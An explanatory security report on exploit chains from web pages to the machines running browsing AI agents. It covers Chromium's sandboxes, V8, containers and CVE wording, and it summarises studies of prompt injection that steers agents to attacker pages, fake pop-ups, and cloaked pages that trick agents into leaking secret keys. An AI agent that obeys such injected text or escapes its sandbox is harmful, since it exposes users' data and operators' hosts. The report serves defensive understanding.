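# Exploit chains from web pages to the host machines of browsing AI agents

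## What happens on the machine when an AI agent opens a web page?

A browsing agent is a program in which a language model chooses which web pages to open and what to do on them. People use these agents to collect information, fill in forms and use websites that have no API. The agent needs a browser, usually an ordinary one such as Chromium (the open-source project behind Google Chrome). The browser runs on a machine called the host, which has an operating system, files, credentials and a network connection.

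The browser loads pages written by strangers, and a hostile page may exploit a flaw in the browser to run its author's code on the host, at first under tight restrictions. The author needs further flaws to escape those restrictions. An exploit chain is a sequence of exploits that each cross one boundary. Its length depends on the boundaries between the page and the host, which are easiest to see by following one ordinary task through the machine.

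### From the request to the page and back

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare what three suppliers charge for a thousand cardboard boxes. The agent's program sends the model the request and a description of the tools the model may call. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a set of browser controls for the company's Claude models, offers 27 tools by default, including ones for loading an address, clicking and taking a screenshot. The model cannot open a page itself, so it returns a short structured message with the name of a tool and its inputs, in this case the navigation tool and the address of the first supplier's price list. The developer's application then carries out the request. With this toolset, none of the browsing runs on Anthropic's systems.

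To carry out the model's request, the application calls an automation library, commonly Playwright, Selenium or Puppeteer, which controls the browser through code. Headless Chromium accepts commands through its DevTools remote debugging protocol, which web developers also use to inspect a running page. In some designs, the model writes the browser-control code itself. In Cloudflare's browser agent, the model writes JavaScript that sends protocol commands to a live session, and OpenAI recommends having its GPT-6 Astra model write whole scripts for a library such as Playwright. In either case, the model produces text and another program acts on it.

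On a server, the browser typically runs headless, which means without a visible window. Chrome's headless mode used to be a separate implementation, but Kvitek explains in *Chrome Headless mode* that it now shares its code with the ordinary browser, and the old version survives only as a standalone program. A flaw in the code that handles pages will therefore generally be present in both modes.

The browser fetches the supplier's page, parses the HTML into a tree of elements (the document object model, or DOM) and runs the page's scripts, which may change the tree or fetch more material. It returns a result only after these steps. Kvitek gives this order for the headless command that prints a page's contents, and contrasts it with a plain download tool such as curl, which would return the HTML source unchanged. If a script loads the first supplier's box prices, that source may contain an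 empty table. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a lighter alternative that retrieves a page's text without giving the agent a browser to operate, does not support pages built with JavaScript, and Anthropic directs developers to the full browser for those.

So the supplier's code has run before the model receives a word of the supplier's text.

Browsing agents either extract the DOM as structured text or analyse an image of the rendered page, according to *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025), a security analysis of the open-source agent Browser Use. Anthropic's toolset supports both methods. Its page-reading tool returns the accessibility tree, the outline that browsers build for screen readers, and tags each element so that the model can request a click on element 4, for example. Developers should cap this output at 50,000 characters. Screenshots show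 what the tree leaves out, such as an interface that a script draws pixel by pixel.

The second supplier shows a price only after the visitor picks a quantity. The model reads the outline, requests a click on the quantity box, gets the changed page back and reads the price. It then moves on to the third supplier. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the equivalent for operating a whole desktop, calls this cycle of tool request and result the "agent loop". The loop repeats without further input from the user until the model answers in plain text. Each time the loop loads an address, another site can run code in the browser.

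### Code for the browser, words for the model

A page can affect the agent through its code, which runs in the browser engine, and through its text, which goes to the model.

An exploit uses the page's code to make the browser misbehave, and it requires nothing from the model beyond choosing the address. In prompt injection, the page contains text that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes follows instructions in page content even when they conflict with the user's, and OpenAI advises developers to treat everything on the screen as untrusted.

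Defences against prompt injection do little against browser exploits, and vice versa. Anthropic runs classifiers over what the browser returns, such as page text and screenshots, to flag probable injections. But an exploit may finish running before there is anything to scan, and it need not leave a trace in the visible text. Even a fully patched browser will render an injected sentence like any other text.

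An attacker can still combine the two. Injected text on a harmless site, such as in a customer review, might send the agent to an address that hosts an exploit. An attacker can also use an exploit to mislead the agent. Guancheng Li and Zheng Wang of Xuanwu Lab, a security research group at the Chinese company Tencent, point out in *AI Web Crawler Security White Paper* that whoever controls the browser can alter the results it returns and so "poison" the decisions that depend on them. In the case of the boxes, the attacker could decide which supplier looks cheapest.

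### The vocabulary of attacks

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone break a rule the program should enforce. An exploit is the code or input that uses the flaw.

Remote code execution means an attacker can run code they choose on someone else's machine over a network. Any web page with a script already runs someone else's code on the user's machine, but the browser's JavaScript engine normally limits that code to what web pages may do. The code can rearrange the page, for example, but can't read the user's files. In a browser, the term applies only when an attacker gets past the engine's limits and runs arbitrary machine instructions with whatever rights the browser process has.

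Attackers usually break into a browser through memory corruption, in which a flaw lets them write to parts of a program's memory that should be out of reach. According to the developers of V8, Chromium's JavaScript engine, every Chrome exploit caught in real use from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in a renderer process, which parses a page and runs its scripts. In 60% of those cases, the flaw was in V8. These figures cover only detected attacks and are now several years old.

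Remote code execution (RCE) in a renderer does not by itself give an attacker control of the host, provided that the renderer's restrictions are in force. A report of "RCE" in a browser, without further detail, leaves unclear where the attacker's code ran. Li and Wang specify that several AI products they tested were at risk of remote code execution *outside* the sandbox.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that an attacker exploits before a fix is available. An N-day is a vulnerability that the maker has publicly fixed but that attackers can still exploit on systems without the fix installed; the N stands for the number of days that have passed. Li and Wang cite statistics from Google's Project Zero team that say over 1,600 security vulnerabilities were fixed in Chrome between 2020 and 2025. Each became a potential N-day when it was fixed, though only some would be useful to an attacker.

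In a drive-by attack, loading the page is enough to trigger the exploit, and the victim doesn't have to download or click on anything after arriving. When an AI agent visits the page, the model's choice of address, or a redirect from that address, replaces the person's click on a link.

### The boundaries in order

Between a script on the supplier's page and full control of the host there can be as many as five boundaries. From the inside outwards:

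1. The V8 sandbox separates the memory in which the JavaScript engine keeps a page's objects from the rest of the renderer process's memory.
2. The browser sandbox separates the renderer process from the operating system around it.
3. A container separates a group of processes from the host's other processes, files and network connections, while they all go on using the same kernel.
4. The host kernel, the core of the operating system, separates programs from the hardware and from one another's memory.
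5. A virtual machine, where there is one, separates a complete guest operating system, with a kernel of its own, from the machine that runs it.

An attacker has to deal with the two sandboxes separately. The V8 developers assume that an attacker can already change any memory inside theirs, because typical flaws in the engine allow this. To corrupt memory elsewhere in the process, the attacker needs another vulnerability, called a V8 sandbox bypass. An attacker who exploits a flaw elsewhere in the renderer, such as in an image decoder, may not need a bypass, because the V8 sandbox surrounds only the engine's own memory.

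An attacker who has taken over the renderer is still confined by the browser sandbox. Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox* describes how, on Linux, the sandbox denies the renderer direct access to the network, hides other processes from it, leaves it with an empty read-only file system and filters its system calls (the requests a program makes to the kernel). The attacker needs a browser-sandbox escape to get past these restrictions.

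The container relies on the host kernel to enforce its isolation, so an attacker who exploits the kernel from inside a container usually defeats both at once. A misconfigured container can also let an attacker escape without a kernel flaw.

Which machine counts as the host depends on how virtual machines are used. Many cloud servers are themselves virtual machines. If a company rents one and runs its agent's browser there, the rented machine is the host, and another boundary separates it from the cloud provider's physical hardware. If the company instead starts a small virtual machine for each browsing session, the host is the machine running those virtual machines. To reach that host, an attack from a web page would have to get past the defences inside the small virtual machine and then break out of the virtual machine itself.

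Few deployments have all five. A browser on a laptop normally has no container around it, and some server operators switch the browser sandbox off. Li and Wang write that an attacker who exploits a browser with its sandbox disabled directly gains a shell (a command line) on the host. That is true if the browser runs directly on the server, but if it runs in a container, the attacker gets a shell inside the container and must still escape it. How hard that is depends on how the operator has configured the container.

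### Whose machine is the host?

The host is the machine that runs the browser, and it is often separate from the machines that run the model and the agent loop. OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026) describes a setup in which the loop runs in a programmer's notebook, the model runs on OpenAI's servers, and the browser runs on a Linux desktop supplied by another company, Daytona. An exploit in a page would run on the Daytona desktop. It would not by itself reach the notebook or the model, although the attacker could send false results back to both.

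Agents fall into three broad types by where the browser runs.

**An agent in a user's desktop browser.** Claude in Chrome is an extension that works in the browser the user already has open, with the accounts the user has signed in to. It takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, and Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* cautions that anything visible there becomes part of the conversation. In August 2026, Anthropic added a built-in browser to its desktop app as an alternative. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* describes this browser as having no access to the user's tabs, bookmarks or passwords, though the user can bring in logins site by site. This separation protects accounts, which is useful against prompt injection, but the host is still the user's own machine, as it is with the extension. This is true even when the user directs the built-in browser from a phone,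 because the desktop app has to stay open for it to work.

When an agent runs on a developer's machine, a programmer either starts the browser from a script or runs an agent program such as OpenClaw, which can use a separate agent-only browser profile or attach to the owner's real, signed-in Chrome. The developer's computer is then the host, and it tends to hold source code and access keys. Programs commonly read these keys from environment variables, which are settings a program inherits from the program that started it, and a browser launched from a script may inherit them too. OpenAI therefore tells developers to start the browser with an empty set of environment variables and to disable extensions and local file access where possible. Its sample code also explicitly turns on Chromium's sandbox.

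Developers can add a container. Anthropic's reference setup for computer use runs a Linux desktop with Firefox inside one. In its container recipe, OpenAI warns against mounting personal files, credentials or the Docker socket (the control channel for the container software) in the container. OpenAI describes this setup as suitable for local experiments on a trusted host, but calls for isolated hosts or virtual machines for a deployed service.

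**A server-side browser shared by many users.** When someone types the question about boxes into an online assistant, the browser may run on a server belonging to the service or to a specialist provider, and that server is then the host. Li and Wang describe the typical arrangement as a pool of browsers in long-lived containers, which serves several AI products and many users' queries at once. They add that the pool may share a cluster or network segment with the company's databases, internal interfaces and the machines that run its models. A page that one user's agent opens in such a pool could also interfere with other users' tasks. Cloudflare's browser agent instead opens a fresh session for each call and closes it afterwards, which leaves less of one user's activity for the next page to find.

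## Why are browsing agents more exposed to hostile pages than people are?

A browser exploit can run only when a browser loads the page that carries it, so exposure depends first on how often that happens. People go back to many of the same sites day after day. An agent comparing box prices has to open whatever the search turns up, including suppliers its user has never heard of. It may do this for thousands of users at once, usually with nobody watching the screen. A person might close a tab that looks wrong or wonder why the browser crashed, while the service running an agent may record the same crash as one failed page load among many.

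### How volume adds up

Suppose that 1 page load in 10 million meets a working exploit. This number is invented for illustration, and so are the two browsing rates below. If p is the chance that a single load meets an exploit, then 1 − p is the chance that it doesn't, and (1 − p)^n is the chance that n loads in a row all turn out harmless. The chance of meeting at least one exploit is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

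If one page in 10 million is hostile, a person who loads 100 pages a day (36,500 a year) has about a 0.4% chance of loading at least one hostile page in a year. A service that loads 50,000 pages a day (18.25 million a year) has about an 84% chance.

These results depend heavily on p. If p is 1 in 100 million, the service's chance falls to about 17%, and at 1 in a billion it is under 2%. Data from live websites doesn't yet give a precise value for p. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test pages from the AI search company Perplexity and two universities, draws on pages that a deployed browser agent had read over about a year. Language models judged 58,036 of these pages to contain a prompt injection. But automatic filters had already flagged the pages the researchers started with, so the count doesn't show what share of all pages is hostile. It also covers injected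 text, not browser exploits.

Five hundred people who each load 100 pages a day have the same 84% chance that at least one of them meets an exploit, so the figure doesn't mean that each page is more dangerous to an agent than to a person. But the exploits those people met would be spread over 500 separate computers, while the ones the service met would all reach its own machines, which many users may share.

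The formula also assumes that page loads are independent, but real attacks come in clusters. A malicious advertisement may appear on thousands of pages over one weekend, and a service's browsers tend to run the same version, so an exploit that works on one will probably work on the rest. In the example, the service meets an average of 1.8 exploits a year. If they all came in one year out of ten, the service would have a 10% chance of meeting any in a given year, but it would meet 18 in the bad year.

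A targeted attack violates the assumption more severely. An attacker targeting this service will put the exploit where its agents are likely to go, and p may be close to 1 for those page loads. The total number of pages then matters less than how easily an outsider can influence which pages the agent visits.

### Steering an agent to a chosen address

Attackers can reach agents in the same ways they reach people, such as through a link in a forum, an advertisement or a site built to rank well in search results. They can also use prompt injection, placing text on one page that can cause the agent to open another.

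*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has no access to the agent or the user's request and can only post comments or reviews, place advertisements, or alter shared material such as forum threads and documents. The researchers found it effective to disguise the injected text as help with the user's task, such as a fake system note recommending a "new website" for a more complete analysis. In the boxes example, an attacker might post a review on the first supplier's page claiming that the current price list has moved to another address. The paper reports success rates of 80% to 100% across four agents and nine kinds of harmful action, including switching on the user's camera and leaking passwords.

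Injected text only has to get the agent to load one page to deliver a browser exploit. Loading a page is a smaller request than revealing a password, and it resembles the agent's routine work. Injected text can also make an agent misuse its tools, which requires no browser exploit.

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, measured this step directly. They used copies of six well-known websites, including Gmail and LinkedIn, and put persuasive text with a link or button in places that ordinary users can edit, such as the location of a calendar event. They tested six models on all 630 combinations of 18 tasks and 35 of these texts. They counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the link or button and landed on the attacker's site, because the attacker controls everything the agent sees from then on. Attacks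 succeeded in 948 of 3,780 runs, or 25%. The rate was 13% for GPT-5 and 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Buttons worked more than three times as often as links, and mentioning the user's task raised the success rate by up to nearly six times.

Newer models seem to resist simple attacks much better than older ones. Saban's *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) argues that the high published success rates come mostly from models since retired and from the weakest model in each study. Saban wrote new attacks by hand, based on descriptions in earlier papers, and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of the 140 attempts on multi-step browser tasks succeeded, though the true success rate could be as high as 2.6%. Saban also cites Anthropic's own tests, in which browser injections succeeded 49.36% of the time against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% against Sonnet 4.6.

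In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Saban replayed 50 attacks from an older test set on current models, with less reassuring results for page loads. The models attempted the harmful action in only 1 of 30 cases with pop-ups, but in 5 of 20 cases where the malicious text was part of the page's content. In most of those five, the model tried to navigate to an address where the attacker wanted data sent. Login walls in the test setup limited the damage, but they would not have helped against an exploit on the page itself. Twenty cases are too few for a reliable rate.

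Whether the attacker can revise the text after a failure explains much of the disagreement between studies. Chen and colleagues tested injections from live websites on seven models and, with the wording unchanged, succeeded on only 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. They then had an automated attacker rewrite each injection in response to the agent's behaviour, with up to 64 attempts per task. The success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 95% against Kimi K2. Saban had also tried an automated attacker, which failed in all 100 runs, but it had only five attempts per case. Neither study shows how often such an attacker could make an agent load a page. Chen and colleagues counted wrong answers and changes to files, messages and other data. Against Sonnet 5, the success rate was 41% for wrong answers but only 8% for changes, and the rate for page loads could be closer to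 either.

Pop-ups remain effective when the attacker can adapt them. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, designed pop-ups that look like routine notices, such as an expired session or a check that the visitor is human. The button's destination appears only in the page's HTML, so a defence that inspects screenshots can't detect where the click leads. The attacker knew how each defence worked and had up to ten rounds to refine the pop-up. On average, about 92% of attacks ended with the agent doing what the attacker wanted, such as typing into a fake sign-in form. An exploit on the page that the button opens would have needed only the click. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) reports rates above 70% for pop-ups on copies of 26 real websites, but leaves out runs in which the agent failed because the page was too complicated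 for it. Counting those runs would give a lower rate, which is the one a service's operator would care about.

The model is also poor at detecting malicious web addresses. *MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 61,845 disguised malicious addresses and found that they struggled to detect the more elaborate disguises. An operator can restrict the agent to a list of approved addresses, but testers have bypassed such lists in some products, and an agent that can only visit familiar sites is of little use for tasks such as finding new suppliers.

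Even a low success rate may be enough against a busy service. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 agent runs a day read a planted review and each has a 1% chance of following its link. By the same formula, the chance that at least one agent follows the link on the first day is 87%. The runs aren't independent, though, because the same model will often respond to the same text in the same way, so the attacker might get no visits or a great many.

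### Pages that only agents see

A site can show different pages to different visitors, a practice called cloaking. Phishing sites use it to show security scanners a harmless page while people see the fake login form. To use cloaking against agents, an attacker first has to recognise them.

Websites can tell agents from people by fingerprinting, which combines many small details that a visitor's software reveals. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, set up test websites and recorded 1,383 visits by six agents, several older automation tools and people. They collected network addresses, the opening message of each encrypted connection, and browser details such as screen size and permissions. A classifier using all of this data identified with 99.3% accuracy which tool, if any, had made each visit. Accuracy was 93.1% with browser details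 alone and 59.6% with network addresses alone.

Agents in the cloud were the easiest to recognise. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, for example, always reported a screen of 1280 × 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, and it identified itself in its requests. Agents on a user's own computer shared that user's network address and often the same kind of connection, so they were recognisable mainly by browser details. Some agents offer a stealth mode, but this often made them easier to detect because the altered details contradicted one another. The 99.3% figure probably overstates what a site could achieve on the open web, since all the human visits came from the researchers' own two Linux computers.

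*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) made a harder comparison, between 56 students on their own computers and seven agents. Browser details alone gave an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 would mean no missed or false identifications. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements gave 0.999. For example, ChatGPT Agent pastes text into forms, and the open-source agent Browser Use leaves about five milliseconds between keystrokes. These signals take longer to collect because the agent has to act on the page first.

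An attacker can also use a much less accurate bot detector than a shop needs. The shop loses sales when it mistakes customers for bots, but an attacker who recognises only half of the agents can still attack that half.

Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, ran a small test of cloaking against agents. The test site showed people ordinary software documentation but showed agents a request to authenticate themselves with a secret key stored on the user's machine. The attack worked on Cursor, an AI-assisted coding program, with all three models tested. The hidden page contained malicious instructions but no browser exploit, so the test shows that attacks through agent-only pages can work, but not that anyone has delivered an exploit this way.

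Cloaking would mainly give the attacker more time to use an exploit. Someone investigating the page would see a harmless shop, as would a scanner that didn't resemble an agent. Fewer people could capture the exploit and report the flaw, so it might stay unfixed for longer. The fingerprint could also help the attacker choose an exploit, because it normally includes the browser's version and operating system. During the tests by Fayolle and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent reported version 141 of Chromium, while the researchers' own Chrome was at version 144. The reported version isn't always correct, however. An agent called Crawl4AI reported an older version than the one it was running.

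Defenders can respond with scanners that pose as agents, as Zychlinski proposes. Cloud agents are uniform, so their browser details should be easy to copy. Their network addresses would be harder to imitate, and so would the cryptographic signatures that some of them attach to their requests.

### Didn't crawlers already have this problem?

For decades, search engines have used unattended programs to fetch strangers' pages in enormous volume. Messaging services also fetch pages automatically to preview shared links. It is reasonable to ask whether browsing agents add any new exposure.

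Many older programs that fetch web pages have fewer components that an exploit can attack. According to Fayolle and colleagues, crawlers that gather training data, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, use simple download tools that can't run a page's scripts. The researchers also left the ordinary ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity assistants out of their agent tests because these typically fetched pages in a similar way. A program without a JavaScript engine can't be attacked through a flaw in one, although it may have other flaws. Link preview services that read only a page's title also have little exposure, but those that open the page in a browser to take a screenshot are roughly as exposed as an agent.

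The objection is largely correct for crawlers that run a full browser. They load many hostile pages with nobody watching, and websites have long recognised and deceived them. Attackers can also steer them, because they follow links. Agents cost more to run per page, so a large crawler may well load more pages than any agent and be more exposed as a result.

Agents can reach some pages that stop crawlers. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, scripted browsers failed when two of the protection systems presented a challenge, such as a CAPTCHA. OpenClaw and Claude in Chrome, both using Claude Sonnet 4.5, got past every protection on the test sites. An attacker could therefore place an exploit behind a challenge that keeps out most scanners and still expect some agents to reach it.

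Agents also let an attacker choose victims by what they are working on. A crawler visits a page about hospital payroll software because it visits everything, but an agent is more likely to be there because someone, quite possibly at a hospital, is thinking of buying the software.

A crawler normally runs on servers set aside for crawling, but four of the six agents in the study by Fayolle and colleagues can run on a user's own computer, alongside the user's files and signed-in accounts.

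## How does the browser sandbox contain a hostile page, and how does it fail?

When an agent loads a page with a working exploit, the attacker's code starts in a process that can do very little by itself. Chromium divides its work among several processes and gives the fewest rights to the ones that handle pages, because most attacks arrive through pages.

### Chromium's processes and their rights

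Chromium's *Security for Agents*, a guide for AI programs that search the browser for flaws, ranks the main processes by how tightly the operating system restricts them.

| Process | Work | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer (usually several) | Parses pages and runs their scripts | Strongest sandbox |
| Utility (often several) | Handles smaller separate jobs | Strongest sandbox |
| GPU | Draws pages with the graphics hardware | Weaker sandbox |
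| Network service | Exchanges data with websites | Weaker sandbox |
| Browser | Manages tabs, permissions and stored data | No sandbox |

On some platforms, the GPU or network process has no sandbox either, according to Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues*.

A renderer can work with so few rights because it doesn't need to touch the disk, the network or any device directly. It uses a system called Mojo to send a message to a process that can. If the page with the box prices includes a photograph, for example, the renderer sends the network service a request to fetch it.

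A renderer may also escape the sandbox by sending Mojo messages that exploit a flaw in the code handling them and so take over the receiving process. Google's *The Chromium Chronicle #5* therefore tells programmers working on the browser process to assume that all other processes are "already compromised and out to trick you". It also warns them not to parse untrusted data there in C++, where it is easy to corrupt memory by mistake.

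### How Linux enforces the sandbox

Each operating system has its own tools for restricting a process. On Linux, which many servers use, Chromium needs two layers, according to its *Linux Sandboxing* document. One hides resources from the renderer, and the other limits which system calls the renderer can make.

Chromium uses namespaces to hide resources from renderers. A namespace gives a process its own version of something that programs normally share, such as the list of running processes or the set of network connections. Chromium puts renderers in a separate process namespace and an empty network namespace, so a renderer has no network connection it could use to contact the company's database. A helper process makes the file system look empty by changing the renderer's root directory. Chromium also removes any administrator powers that the renderer inherited.

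Creating namespaces used to require administrator rights, so Chromium came with a small privileged program to create them. Since version 43, it has instead used user namespaces where the kernel supports them. User namespaces let an ordinary program create the other namespaces.

A renderer that can see none of the host's resources can still make system calls, and a flaw in the kernel code behind any one of them could give an attacker control of the kernel. Chromium reduces this exposure with a kernel feature called seccomp-BPF. Chromium compiles a small filter program for each type of process and gives it to the kernel, which runs it on every system call the process makes. The filter can allow the call, refuse it, or have the kernel send the process a signal so that other code can imitate the call or pass the request to a more privileged process. Because the filter runs early, a refused call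 never reaches most of the kernel code that would have carried it out.

Filters are difficult to write because developers need a complete list of the system calls the browser might make, including calls from libraries they didn't write. If they leave out a necessary call, some pages may stop working, but every extra call they permit exposes more of the kernel.

Filters alone would also leave gaps, because a system call's effect can be hard to judge from the call itself. A filter can easily block the calls meant for altering another process's memory, but Linux also lists running processes in a directory called /proc, so a program may be able to interfere with another process just by opening a file there. Namespaces close this gap by hiding the other processes and their entries. The GPU process relies on seccomp-BPF for both layers, which helps explain why its sandbox is weaker.

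### Keeping websites apart

The restrictions described so far protect the machine from a page, but not one website from another. Suppose the agent has signed in to the second supplier's site to see trade prices, and the first supplier's page is hostile. Browsers normally stop one site's scripts from reading another site's data, but some of the checks happen in the renderer, and an attacker who controls the renderer can skip them. If both sites shared a renderer, the attacker could read the account details from its memory.

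Chromium separates sites through site isolation, which its *Process Model and Site Isolation* describes. On desktop systems, Chromium locks each renderer to a single site and puts a page from another site in a different process, even when that page appears in a frame within the first. The browser process keeps its own record of these locks and checks renderers' requests for stored data against it, so it doesn't rely on a renderer to identify its site correctly. The network service also withholds sensitive responses, such as HTML and JSON, from renderers locked to other sites.

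With these protections in place, an attacker who controls one renderer should be unable to read other sites' cookies, saved passwords, stored data or frame contents. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* lists these limits and several known gaps. Images and some other types of file from other sites have no protection by default. The document also lists a defence for SameSite cookies as unfinished. Browsers normally leave these cookies out of a request to a site when a different site triggers it. An attacker might use the gap to send the second supplier a request with the agent's login attached. The attacker shouldn't be able to read the reply, but the request alone might change something in the account.

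A "site" normally includes every address under one registered domain, so shop.example.com and accounts.example.com can share a process unless someone has configured Chromium to separate them. An agent on a phone may also have less protection between sites than the same agent on a laptop. Chrome for Android isolates only some sites, mainly those where people log in. Chrome for iOS has no site isolation, and neither does Android's WebView, the component that apps use to display web pages.

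### Why the JavaScript engine has its own barrier

V8 has a sandbox of its own inside the renderer because its flaws are unusually hard to prevent.

V8's developers illustrate the difficulty with an invented function that goes through a list and replaces some items. The function checks the list's length and then converts an item to a number. This conversion can run a script from the page that shortens the list. The function then writes its result to a position that no longer belongs to the list and corrupts memory.

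A memory-safe programming language such as Rust would probably prevent this error in hand-written code. But V8 also translates a page's scripts into machine code while they run, and its compiler can introduce the same error by leaving out a necessary length check. Writing the compiler in a different language would not prevent that, because the mistake is in the compiler's logic. About half of the flaws that people have found and exploited in V8 were in its compilers.

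The V8 sandbox is designed to limit what an attacker can do with such a flaw. An attacker who can corrupt V8's memory would normally overwrite a pointer (the full address of some data) inside an object with an address elsewhere in the process. With the sandbox, the object instead contains a 40-bit offset from the start of a reserved region. The region is one terabyte (2^40 bytes) long, so every offset the attacker could write leads back into it. For data outside the region, the object contains an index into a table that the attacker can't modify, so the attacker can pick a different entry but can't add a new address. The sandbox slows V8 by about 1% or less on typical workloads.

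Salvatore Gulizia reported a Chrome flaw in 2026. Help Net Security's *Google patches actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-85046)* (2026) quotes Gulizia as saying that an attacker could turn it into "arbitrary read/write on the JavaScript heap", the memory inside the V8 sandbox. Attackers exploited the flaw, but they would presumably also have needed a V8 sandbox bypass to take over the rest of the renderer.

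The barrier is meant only to stop an attacker from writing to memory outside it. Its designers assume that the attacker can already read that memory, for example by measuring side effects in the processor. In 2024, the V8 developers wrote that they still had problems to solve before the barrier would be a strong security boundary. Nearly all the holes known then were simple errors, such as missing length checks, which existing tools can catch. The developers therefore hoped that the barrier would eventually be easier to defend than V8 itself.

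### From the page to the operating system

If the first supplier's page exploits a flaw in V8, the attacker can read and change anything in the engine's region of memory. This alone is of little use, because the page's scripts could already read and change most of the page's objects. The attacker still can't run machine code of their choice.

With a V8 sandbox bypass, the attacker can corrupt the rest of the renderer's memory and run machine code there. They can then send Mojo messages that no normal renderer would send, and make any system call that the filter allows. They can also impersonate the scripts that browser extensions insert into pages, so they could send false reports to an agent built as an extension.

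The attacker still can't open the user's files, see other programs or connect directly to the network. They can ask the network service to send data to their own server, as any web page can, but they may not have much to send yet, because the renderer mostly contains the supplier's own page.

To reach the operating system, the attacker needs a flaw outside the renderer, either in another Chromium process that accepts messages from the renderer or in the operating system itself. *The V8 Heap Sandbox* (saelo, 2024) shows a typical chain that starts in V8 as three bugs: one in V8, one in the V8 sandbox and one in Chrome's sandbox. A chain that starts elsewhere in the renderer may need only two.

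An attacker who takes over the GPU process gains more rights but usually remains in a sandbox, and may need another flaw to get out. Taking over the browser process gives them all the rights of the account that runs the browser. On a laptop, they could then read the user's files, steal the cookies of every site and start other programs. In a container, they could do the same with whatever the container holds.

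A sandbox escape doesn't always involve memory corruption. *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Google's description of a flaw that would have let a compromised renderer trick the browser process into reading local files. The flaw had been in the code for about 13 years when Google found it with an AI system in early 2026. An attacker could have used it to steal a file of access keys without running any code outside the sandbox.

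An attacker can skip the browser process by exploiting a kernel flaw, if the flaw is in a part of the kernel that the renderer can still reach through the filter. But the kernel controls every process on the machine, so an attacker who takes it over gets more access than the browser's account allows and usually also escapes any container.

### How to read a vulnerability record

Each publicly listed vulnerability has an identifier, such as CVE-2026-7923, and a short description. Google writes the descriptions for Chrome in a standard form that gives the type of flaw, the component, the first version with the fix and what an attacker could do. The last item shows which boundary the flaw crosses.

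Some records describe an attacker executing code "inside a sandbox" or "inside the sandbox", meaning the browser sandbox. Such an attacker controls the renderer and nothing more. The wording doesn't show whether the attacker also needs a V8 sandbox bypass. *Google fixes first actively exploited Chrome zero-day of 2026* (Paganini, 2026) quotes it for CVE-2026-2441, a flaw in the code that handles CSS, the language for styling web pages.

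Other records describe an attacker "who had compromised the renderer process". The bugs in these records are second-stage bugs, useful only to someone who already controls a renderer. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7923* (2026) describes one in Skia, the library that Chrome uses to draw two-dimensional graphics. The attacker could make Skia write outside its allotted memory and "potentially perform a sandbox escape". OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-9893* (2026) uses the same wording for a use-after-free in Skia, a flaw in which a program keeps using memory it has already released.

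A page that exploits a second-stage bug must also contain a working exploit for the renderer. Both Skia records end with "via a crafted HTML page", as do those for renderer flaws, so the phrase doesn't show whether a bug requires that additional exploit.

When neither qualification appears, a single flaw may be enough to escape the sandbox. SecurityWeek describes CVE-2026-10881, a flaw in the graphics engine ANGLE, as letting remote attackers escape Chrome's sandbox through crafted pages, and mentions no earlier compromise.

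Severity ratings are a less reliable guide to the stage of an attack. Under Chromium's guidelines, an escape that requires a compromised renderer is normally High, while a complete chain is Critical. CVE-2026-7923 is High, as expected, but CVE-2026-9893 is Critical despite identical wording. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-17991* (2026) uses the same wording for a flaw that Google rated Low.

The numerical scores can also mislead. Both Skia flaws score 8.3 out of 10, but Intruder's *CVE-2026-125350* (2026) gives 8.8 to a flaw in Chrome's XML code that lets an attacker compromise only the renderer. The difference comes from how attack complexity and scope are scored. CVE-2026-9893 is rated as having high attack complexity, which lowers its score, and a "changed" scope, which raises it because the damage extends beyond the flawed component. The XML flaw has low complexity and an unchanged scope. CVE-2026-10881,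 which can apparently take an attacker from the page out of the sandbox, scores 9.6.

Both entries also list user interaction as required. For a browsing agent this is no obstacle, because a visit to the page is enough.

An operator can tell from the version number whether a particular browser is affected. Chrome 148.0.7778.96 has the fix for CVE-2026-7923, a flaw in Skia, but the fix for a second Skia flaw, CVE-2026-9893, came only with 148.0.7778.216. An agent still running the earlier version would be exposed to the second flaw.

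### How many escapes has Chrome fixed?

There seems to be no official total of sandbox escapes for 2025 or 2026. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), the release note for a July version with 370 security fixes, lists flaws by severity, type and component. An entry such as "Use after free in Compositing" doesn't show whether an attacker could use the flaw to escape the sandbox. Getting a yearly total therefore requires reading the individual records and sorting them by their wording.

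Five Chrome releases in 2026 fixed at least eight possible sandbox escapes. Four are CVE-2026-7923, CVE-2026-9893, CVE-2026-10881 and CVE-2026-17991. The other four were fixed in a single June update, according to *Google Patches Five Critical Chrome Webrowser Bugs* (2026), a report from the small news site Security Point Break. The true total is probably much higher, since Chrome had fixed over 1,800 flaws of all kinds by late July, according to SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace*.

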